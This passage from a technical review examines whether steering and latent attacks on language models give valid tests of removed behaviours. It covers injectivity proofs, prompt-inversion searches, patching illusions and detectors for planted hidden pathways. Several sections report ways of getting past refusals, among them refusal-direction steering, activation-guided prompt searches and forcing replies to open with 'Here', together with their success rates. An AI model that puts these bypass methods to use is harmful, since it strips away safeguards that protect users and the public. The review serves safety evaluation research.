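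O'Brien and colleagues built models that could serve as such a control. They trained language models from scratch after filtering material related to dangerous biology out of the training text, so the models never learned most of it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training, including LAT. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, since filtering had not removed their ability to read and reason.

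## Proofs and searches on whether a prompt could produce the attacked state

Mishra and colleagues base their warning about steering results on a proof that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt produces. The proof is the strongest form of the false alarm objection because it covers every prompt, including untried ones.

### Different prompts leave different activations

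The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but random starting weights have zero probability of producing one.

The squared distance between two prompts' last activations is an analytic function of the model's weights. Analytic functions are very smooth, and each is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different last activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random weights almost surely give them different activations too. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region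 with volume onto a set without volume.

They also compared 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, on six models and found no two with the same activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The proof doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do, but rounding seems to matter only when it is coarse. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits.

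If every prompt has its own activations, the prompt should be recoverable from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the activations at every position of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the matching activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. For a prompt of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 2.56 million trials, while trying every possible prompt would take about 10^102. On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

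### Three theorems about steering

Injectivity means that no two prompts produce the same state, but it doesn't show which states a prompt can produce. For that, Mishra and colleagues use a counting argument. All possible prompts can be listed one after another, so they produce at most countably many states. These states are separate points in a continuous space, and the paper calls the rest of the space "holes".

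Their first theorem is that a random steering vector almost surely won't carry any reachable state onto another. To do so, the vector would have to equal the difference between two reachable states, and there are only countably many such differences.

Real steering vectors, unlike random ones, are usually differences between averages of the model's own activations, so adding one might produce a state that a prompt can also produce. If each average came from a single prompt, the vector would be prompt A's activation minus prompt B's, and adding it to B's activation would give A's. The second theorem shows that when each average includes at least two prompts, an exact match again has probability zero.

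The proof of the second theorem assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side. This assumption fails for chat models, because their format begins every prompt with the same tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since subtracting one average from the other cancels any contribution they share.

In the third theorem, an adversary chooses the vector so that the activations match those of another prompt at one position. The match almost surely fails at the next token, because the same vector would also have to equal the difference between the two prompts' activations there. The theorem assumes one vector is used throughout, so it doesn't cover a latent attack that can choose a separate vector for each position. Such an attack could copy the activations of another prompt of the same length into every position of a layer, and the resulting state would be one that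 a prompt produces.

### Looking for the missing prompts

Mishra and colleagues then searched for matching prompts on three small chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They used a vector that steers the model away from refusal on ten harmful requests, and a vector that gives it an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions.

With natural activations, SIPIT recovered the original prompts on all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. But this failure is weak evidence about the behavior. No tokens precede the first position, so it can take only as many states as the vocabulary has tokens, and adding a vector of any noticeable size will almost certainly produce a state that matches none of them. SIPIT should fail in the same way with a vector that makes a model slightly more polite. It also assumes that the matching prompt is as long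 as the original.

The experimenters next accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. This usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, even under stronger steering. When they ran the recovered prompt without steering, the model behaved normally. They take this as a sign that steering moves activations in a direction that no other prompt reproduces. The result also shows that ordinary distance between activations is a poor guide to behavior, since the model refused from the nearest state the search found but complied from the steered state.

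SIPIT can't find longer prompts, so Mishra and colleagues also tried many-shot prompts with up to 64 examples of compliance. On the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples often got past the refusal, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. On the other two models, the distance also grew, but only slightly. The researchers conclude that many-shot prompts and steering get past refusal by different internal means.

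The distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without examples, both runs process the same text, so at the steered layer their activations differ only by the steering vector. Adding dozens of examples changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so the total distance was likely to grow whether or not the examples also weakened refusal the way steering does. Measuring only the movement along the refusal direction would be a better test.

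Other searches failed too. An automatic prompt optimizer produced instructions to repeat the steered answer, but the model refused to follow them. Between 1 and 15 free vectors placed before the prompt didn't reproduce the steered answers either, although the theorems don't rule out that they could. That search may have been too weak, in which case the failures with real text are also less informative.

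In one case the experimenters showed Llama 3.2 1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. It copied the answer word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. A model can therefore produce identical text from different internal states.

Forcing the response to open with "Here" also produced real compliance. It raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 16 to 96 percent on Llama 3.2 1B, from 56 to nearly 100 percent on Qwen, and from 48 to 77 percent on Gemma. Steering reached 98 to 100 percent. These are the three models on which no search reproduced the steered state, yet a tester who had used steering to predict that text could get past their refusals would have been right.

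### A grid of reachable states

The theorems concern exact matches, and almost any perturbation, even a tiny or harmless one, gives a state that no prompt produces exactly. Suppose the state at some layer consists of two numbers. Prompts can produce any state whose numbers are multiples of 0.01, with the first between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 1. The model answers in German if the first number is above 5, and insults the user if the second is above 5. An ordinary prompt gives the state (2, 0.5), and a tester tries three perturbations.

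| Perturbation | New state | Behavior | Nearest reachable state | Distance to it | Behavior there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.003, 0) | (2.003, 0.5) | Ordinary | (2, 0.5) | 0.003 | Ordinary |
| (4.003, 0.002) | (6.003, 0.502) | German | (6, 0.5) | 0.004 | German |
| (0.003, 7.002) | (2.003, 7.502) | Insults | (2, 1) | 6.502 | Ordinary |

No prompt produces any of the three new states exactly, so the theorems apply equally to a nudge that changes nothing, a correct finding about German, and a false alarm about insults. The last two differ in whether a prompt can produce a state close enough to the new one to lead to the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

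Requiring an exact match is also too strict when comparing outputs instead of activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity proof to a model's next-token probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely produce different probabilities. By this standard, adding a space to a question would count as changing the model's behavior.

In a real model, the distance from an attacked state to the nearest state a prompt can produce depends on how many dimensions affect the behavior. Twenty-token prompts give about 10^102 reachable states. If a perturbation could end anywhere in a ball of 4,096 dimensions, even the best arrangement of that many points would leave some places about 94 percent of the ball's radius from the nearest point (the 4,096th root of 10^−102 is about 0.94). If only 20 dimensions affected the behavior, the same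 number of points could in principle come within about a hundred-thousandth of the radius of every place. A real model's reachable states aren't spread so evenly, and nobody knows how many dimensions matter for a given behavior. The calculation therefore can't settle how close the nearest reachable state is, but it shows that the gaps between reachable states can be huge in the full space even if they are negligible in the dimensions that affect the answer.

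### When nearby states behave alike

Small changes to an activation often have little effect on a model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer. The output hardly changed within certain regions, then changed sharply at their edges. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the edges became sharper with more training and in larger models. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), this robustness also depends on the direction of the change, so no single distance counts as "close enough" in every direction.

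Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, connect these regions to steering. They moved activations along circles, keeping each activation's length constant, and measured how much the next few layers spread neighboring states apart. The natural activations lay in the areas of least spreading, which they call basins. In Llama 3 8B they found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens tended to lie in that basin too.

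If steering moves a state into a basin that natural prompts also reach, the remaining layers may process it much like a natural state, in which case it doesn't matter that no prompt produces exactly that state. This is encouraging for latent attacks, but the published refusal maps come from only two questions, and the experiment steered toward refusal, which is the opposite of what an attacker does.

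Other results from the same work count against latent attacks. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. The artificial activations often shrank in the next layers, while natural ones usually grew. At the layer where this difference was clearest, comparing growth alone identified the natural activation in more than 96 percent of natural-artificial pairs. An attack could therefore produce states that text doesn't, even if it matched the natural averages and correlations, which clipping doesn't require. However, the artificial activations became more like natural ones in later layers, so the model may correct some of the difference before it affects the output.

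Ordinary steering can also move activations away from natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving between the activations for related concepts, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Adding a vector moved the activations in a straight line, far from a curved surface fitted to the natural ones. Moving them along the surface produced outputs closer to the model's normal outputs.

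### Searching for text that comes close

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, directly tested whether a prompt could approximately reproduce steered activations. Akar added a steering vector to a model's activations at four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the answer, and recorded the resulting activations. Akar then used gradients to search for text that, when appended to the prompt, would bring the unsteered activations as close as possible to the recorded ones.

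One vector made the model answer in German and the other steered it away from refusal. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Outcome | Vector added directly | Text found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in German (30 prompts) | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| No refusal phrase (22 harmful requests) | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Harmful content, according to a classifier (same requests) | 50.0% | 27.3% |

For German, text reproduced nearly the whole effect, and on three other small models it succeeded on at least 96 percent of prompts. The German vector is a difference of averages, which the second theorem covers. So there may be no prompt that produces a steered state exactly, even though text produces the same behavior almost every time. This shouldn't be surprising, since a user can also get German by asking for it.

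Akar also ran the comparison in reverse, measuring the average shift that the text caused in the activations and using it as a new steering vector. At twice its natural strength, this vector produced German answers 80 percent of the time. The text and the original vector therefore seem to work partly through the same internal change, whereas Mishra and colleagues infer that many-shot prompts work through a different one.

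The text reproduced the vector's effect less well for refusal. It removed refusal phrases at least as well as the vector, but it led to harmful content in only 6 of the 22 cases, compared with 11 for the vector. Some of that gap may be due to chance. Akar saw no strong difference in how closely text matched the two targets, which suggests that the total distance again didn't reflect what mattered for the behavior.

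The two studies also set different tasks. Mishra and colleagues wanted a match at every position, while Akar needed one only at a few positions after the added text. Akar also tried placing the text before the prompt, so it could influence the prompt's activations. At the usual steering strength, this version produced German in 60 percent of cases when the target covered only the formatting tokens, and in 33 percent when it also covered the prompt. Imitating steering at every position therefore seems harder, as Mishra and colleagues would expect.

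Some of the failures come from the search rather than the model. With the German vector at half strength, ordinary text succeeded on 53 percent of prompts, but free vectors used in place of the text succeeded on 97 percent. Rounding those vectors to their nearest tokens produced no German. Doubling the number of search steps raised the rate of harmful content from 27 to 32 percent on Gemma and from 41 to 55 percent on a small Qwen model.

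### From internal directions to working prompts

If researchers can use a direction in the activations to find a prompt that brings out the behavior, the behavior is reachable, regardless of what the theorems imply about the state. Two other groups have tried this with refusal.

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, searched for text that moves activations from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They report that their best method succeeded 80 to 91 percent of the time on four small models. A standard search that targets the output failed almost completely on two of these models.

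They also compared the activations from the text with those from steering. Both reduced the refusal signal, but the text left the activations about as close to normal as random added words did, while steering pushed them further away. Between the steered layers, the steered activations drifted back toward refusal, as if the model were correcting them. The activations from the text stayed away from refusal even at layers the search hadn't targeted. So text can also produce part of what steering does, the shift along one direction, and the rest of the displacement may not be needed.

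The success rates are less certain. Akar re-judged the published outputs with a different classifier and got substantially lower rates. When Akar ran the refusal-direction version on Gemma 2 2B, every answer avoided refusal phrases, but at most 23 percent contained harmful content. Winninger and colleagues had reported 54 percent for that version.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found an even larger gap on Llama 2 7B. Removing the refusal direction from the activations eliminated refusal phrases in 98 percent of answers, and a classifier judged 62 percent harmful. The best text they found using the same direction eliminated refusal phrases in 91 percent of answers, but the classifier judged only 1 percent harmful. None of their five versions of the search exceeded 4 percent on that classifier or 9 percent on a second one. An ordinary search without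 the direction eliminated refusal phrases in 76 percent of answers, and neither classifier judged any of them harmful. Each search was short and had to find one text for many requests, so a longer search or one fitted to each request might do better.

Activations have therefore helped researchers find text that stops refusals, but the evidence that such text produces harmful answers is mixed. One reason may be that the search can succeed by changing what the request means. Winninger and colleagues found that many of their texts led models to write about a bomb and then produce harmless code named "Bomb". The activations looked like those of a harmless request because the model had interpreted the request as harmless.

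Winninger and colleagues suggest using this kind of search to check steering vectors. If the search quickly finds text with the same effect, the steered behavior is probably natural, and if it gets stuck, the behavior probably isn't. The first inference is sound as long as somebody reads the answers. The second is much weaker, because a search can also get stuck when a working prompt exists, as it almost certainly would with the RSA-2048 trigger.

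## Experiments on whether an attack uses pathways the model never uses

When testers can't find a matching prompt, they can instead examine how the attacked model arrives at its answer to check whether the attack worked through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use.

Researchers who try to explain how networks work face the same problem, because they also change activations and draw conclusions from the output. Nearly all of their experiments use simple tasks, such as those involving grammar, pronouns or days of the week. None checks whether training removed a behavior, so applying their results to tests of removal is an inference.

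### A dormant pathway

One common method, activation patching, copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Experimenters can copy the whole activation or only its component along one direction. If the model's answer changes to match the first prompt, they usually conclude that the model stores the relevant information in the part they copied. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong.

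The simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second number to the third to produce its output, which therefore always equals x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so only the third carries x to the output.

An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. This raises their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The hidden state is now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch changes the output through the second number, a route that no input ever uses, but the result can make it seem that the patch found where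 the network stores its input. A latent attack could use this route more directly by adding 2 to the second number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In their test sentences, two people go to a store and one gives something to the other, whom the model has to name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a direction in one feed-forward layer where patching would make the model favor the wrong name. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average. When they removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the preference for the right name.

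This feed-forward part has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect its output. An optimizer therefore has many inert directions to combine with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found a working direction even after replacing this part's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so finding a working direction there can't be evidence of stored knowledge.

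They also patched single facts in a larger GPT-2, for example so that it gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect again disappeared without the inert component. Intervening on a layer can therefore change which fact a model outputs, even if that layer doesn't supply the fact.

Patching the residual stream was more reliable. One direction there flipped 74.8 percent of the predictions in the name task, and still flipped 63.1 percent when the experimenters kept only the component that the relevant attention heads read. At any one position, every earlier layer's update goes into the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch. This is encouraging for latent attacks, which usually act on the residual stream. But the perturbed vector still passes through later feed-forward layers, which may also have dormant directions.

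### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this effect an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the geometry behind it is common but reject the name. They think it reflects how networks spread information over many neurons.

They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The misleading patch in GPT-2 changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a large shift from a single component matters even if the top prediction stays the same. The experiment on facts has a more serious weakness, because it fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction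 may therefore have supplied the answer itself, as an embedding attack can in a test of unlearning.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. In the three-number network, the third number carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a component that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the remainder alone moves it only to 1.8, an effect 80 percent smaller.

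That figure holds only if the remainder keeps its shorter length. If we rescale it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is the full 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The misleading direction then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test therefore can't distinguish the real route from the dormant one in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it.

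The dispute is partly about what an experimenter wants to claim. In a test of removal, a dormant pathway that leads to the behavior is, in a sense, a way the model can still produce it. But if the same kind of pathway exists in a layer with random weights, finding one provides little evidence about what training did.

### Harmless and "pernicious" divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS and adding a difference of averages, move activations away from their natural distribution. They call this divergence harmless if it does not affect the later computation. In the three-number network, changing the first number from 1 to 100 gives (100, 0, 1), a state that no input produces, but the output is still 1.

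They call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a network feeds four numbers into three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Two natural states belong to A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two belong to B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, so it outputs zero on all four states.

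The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this steering vector to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the network outputs "A" even though the other two units are inactive. Adding the same vector to the second B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates the first unit, as natural A states also do. A single steering vector can thus produce the same answer through the ordinary pathway on one prompt and through a hidden pathway on another.

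The hidden activity can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", which the network gives when a number from the context is high enough. This number has to exceed 1.25 in natural runs, but 0.75 is enough after the intervention on the first B state. An attack that seems to have no side effects on the tester's prompts might therefore cause another behavior on different prompts, and the tester could mistake that for a second hidden behavior.

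Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the experimenter claims. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control the output, but not if the claim is that the model itself uses that direction.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a detector's results can't be checked. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on these models' residual streams, in 928 configurations.

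Each intervention was meant to switch the model's choice between two words. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are" instead of "is". In the gender task, a sentence about a king should use "he" instead of "she".

In each configuration with a pathway, Liu and Chen planted 24 units in a later layer. Each unit responds to one direction in the layer's input, but only when the value along that direction exceeds a threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt. If those prompts give values up to 4, the threshold might be 4.3, and an intervention that pushes the value to 5 switches the unit on. Every unit stays off on the benchmark prompts, so the model's answers to them don't change. Liu and Chen could also turn the planted units off and rerun an intervention. If the answer flipped back, the intervention's success had depended on the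 planted pathway.

The pathways come in four versions. In the first, the new units affect the output directly. In the second, they drive one existing neuron, and in the third, they spread the drive over 64. The fourth version spreads it over 128 neurons and clips each neuron's activation to its natural range, so that only the combination of activations is unusual.

Liu and Chen scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success that used a planted pathway than to a randomly chosen success that didn't. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank the two in the wrong order.

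Two of the detectors measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones. One uses the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other, local PCA, uses the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the successes that used planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

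Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The result may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways. Across all interventions, including failures, the same distances identified those dominated by a planted pathway with scores between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance is therefore somewhat informative overall, but not for the successful interventions, which are the ones a tester has to interpret.

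Their own detector looks at the later layers. It first records the range of each feed-forward neuron, at the final position, over natural runs that end in a given answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range for the answer the model gave. The score is the share of a typical natural preference that this clamping removes:

score = (preference before clamping − preference after clamping) / typical natural preference,

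with negative values set to zero. If the model prefers "she" by 4 before clamping and by 1 after, and a typical preference is 3, the score is 1. A variant first moves the activity in each later layer onto the local PCA surface of natural runs. The table gives the AUROC ranges over all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
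| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local PCA, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they appear. A newly planted unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping turns it off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the successes. They treat these versions as a sanity check and the last column as the real test. In the last column, clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on the three larger models, and no detector was reliable for Qwen on the gender task.

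The figures are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of successes that used the planted pathway fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

A further limitation for tests of removal is that the benchmark's planted pathways are silent on its own prompts but may be active on others. The same is true of a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If a latent attack activated a real backdoor, the clamping test might well show activity outside the natural range, and a tester who dismissed the result for that reason would discard a correct finding.

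### Optimized searches find the shortcut

Liu and Chen also ran DAS on the models with planted pathways. For the three versions in which some neurons leave their natural range, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer.

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
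| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

The search followed the gradient to whatever changed the answer most easily, rather than looking specifically for hidden pathways. On the gender task, that was usually the planted shortcut. On the agreement task, the search mostly used GPT-2's own strong mechanism for agreement. Even directions found on the unmodified models often activated the planted units when Liu and Chen applied them to the modified models at up to four times their normal strength.

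Another version of the experiment barred the search from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a model that has lost a behavior. On the gender task, the search still succeeded 8 to 26 percent of the time, and planted pathways dominated 76 to 100 percent of those successes. A latent attack is also a gradient search, so it might succeed on a model whose original mechanism is gone if another route is available.

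Because the planted pathways don't show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models, Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the unmodified versions. They counted the successes in which clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For standard interventions, these made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia and none in Qwen. The restricted search on Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes crossed the threshold.

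Qwen gave different results under the restricted search. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes crossed the threshold with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded, about 30 percent in each case. On the gender task, 12 to 14 percent did. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token, where full patches produced none. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may react to the clamping itself, which would inflate the score.

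In the positive control, on models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the successes that depended on neurons leaving their range, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which every neuron stayed in range. The test also ignores attention and all positions except the last. The clean results therefore suggest that hidden pathways that push neurons out of range are rare under standard interventions on these tasks, but pathways that keep neurons in range could be common without the test detecting them.

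### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

An edit can also have exactly the same effect as the model's own state would. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including one bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the activation at this bit's token without changing the text, then checked the model's next step.

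The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for similar edits in random directions. When the experimenters changed the move, the answer changed accordingly, which shouldn't happen if the edit only pushed the model toward a certain answer.

They then tested an ordinary steering method on two simpler tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples didn't show what the task was. The steering vector, an average taken from prompts with correct examples, was supposed to restore the right behavior.

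Shih and colleagues compared the vector with the natural change, which is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt. They measured the effect of each against the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later layer.

| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
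| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Ratio of the two | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of the correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The effective vectors were enormous by this standard, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural length. That doesn't prove they used a hidden pathway. The correct activation also had almost no effect when the experimenters copied it into a single layer, probably because later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The information about the task may be spread over many positions, in which case an attack at only one of them has to change the activation much more than any natural input would.

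The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. Equally long vectors from other sources had effects of at most 8.5 percent in Llama, but three of them had effects of 61 to 67 percent in Qwen, more than the intended vector. The intended vector's success in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that it represented the task. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

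### What later layers do to a perturbation

Later layers can also change a perturbed activation before it affects the output. Finlayson and colleagues tested this using vectors with the same norm as natural activations but random directions. In Llama, these vectors moved almost immediately into the broad region that natural activations occupy. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers and describe the work as largely exploratory.

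If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, a vector of fixed length should fall short for some tokens and overshoot for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. With the best fixed strength, the most likely next token was Chinese in 68.1 percent of cases. Choosing a separate strength for each activation, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighboring basin, raised the rate to 69.1 percent. On text from a different source, the same change raised the rate from 74.8 to 77.9 percent. These small gains support the idea that where an activation lands matters as well as how far it moves.

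Error correction could mislead a tester in either direction. Suppose later layers move every value between −2 and 2 to 0 and every value between 4 and 8 to 6, and the behavior appears at 6. An attack that starts from 0 and can move the value by at most 1.5 has no effect because the later layers undo it, so the tester would miss a behavior that a natural input with a value of 6 brings out. An attack that moves the value to 5 succeeds because the later layers move it to 6, which is a natural value even if no prompt gives exactly 5. On this reading, a large perturbation can be better evidence than a small one. An attack that moves the value to 50 lands outside both regions, and we can't tell from this example what would happen there.

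The experiments don't agree on which reading is usually right. In the refusal experiment of Finlayson and colleagues, the effect of steering one token carried over to the unsteered tokens after it, as if the perturbation had become a natural state. But when Shih and colleagues added a task vector at one layer and subtracted it a few layers later, the effect disappeared. It survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors also began to affect the answer. In this experiment, the model hadn't turned the perturbation into a lasting state of its own.

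Both results may be right, because the two groups used different tasks and one followed the effect across tokens while the other followed it across layers. A tester could run either check on a latent attack by stopping the perturbation early and seeing whether the behavior continues. If it does, the perturbation is less likely to have been forcing each word.

### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

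Several groups have tried to prevent unnatural states instead of detecting them afterward. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In a synthetic task, the gap between the distributions of edited and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions DAS found worked better on classes that the search hadn't used. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller gap doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and the poor results of the distance detectors support this warning.

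Liu and Chen applied their penalty to the later layers, where a hidden pathway would show up. In GPT-2 on the gender task, the penalty reduced the success rate of DAS from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The share of successes dominated by conspicuous planted pathways fell from nearly all to less than 5 percent. Evidently, the search could find the model's own mechanism once the penalty discouraged planted pathways.

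With the genuine directions excluded, however, the penalty only made success rarer, and planted pathways still dominated 92 to 100 percent of the remaining successes. If a latent attack behaves the same way, a penalty would help most when the original mechanism still exists and much less when training has removed it, the case in which a false alarm is possible.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead moves activations along a curve fitted to natural ones. Across questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, this kept the model's outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than straight-line steering did. The method needs labeled examples and a known order, such as the cycle of the week. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced both with a network that learns the geometry from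 the model's output probabilities. Their paths were more natural than earlier methods' paths for weekdays and months, but less so for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

These methods are hard to use in tests of removal because they need natural examples of the state or output they aim for, and a tester looking for a removed behavior has no prompts that produce it. The tester could record activations from the model before the training, but the training may have changed the activations that go with the behavior. The clipping in latent adversarial training needs no examples of the behavior, but it would not rule out Liu and Chen's fourth kind of pathway, which works with every neuron inside its natural range.
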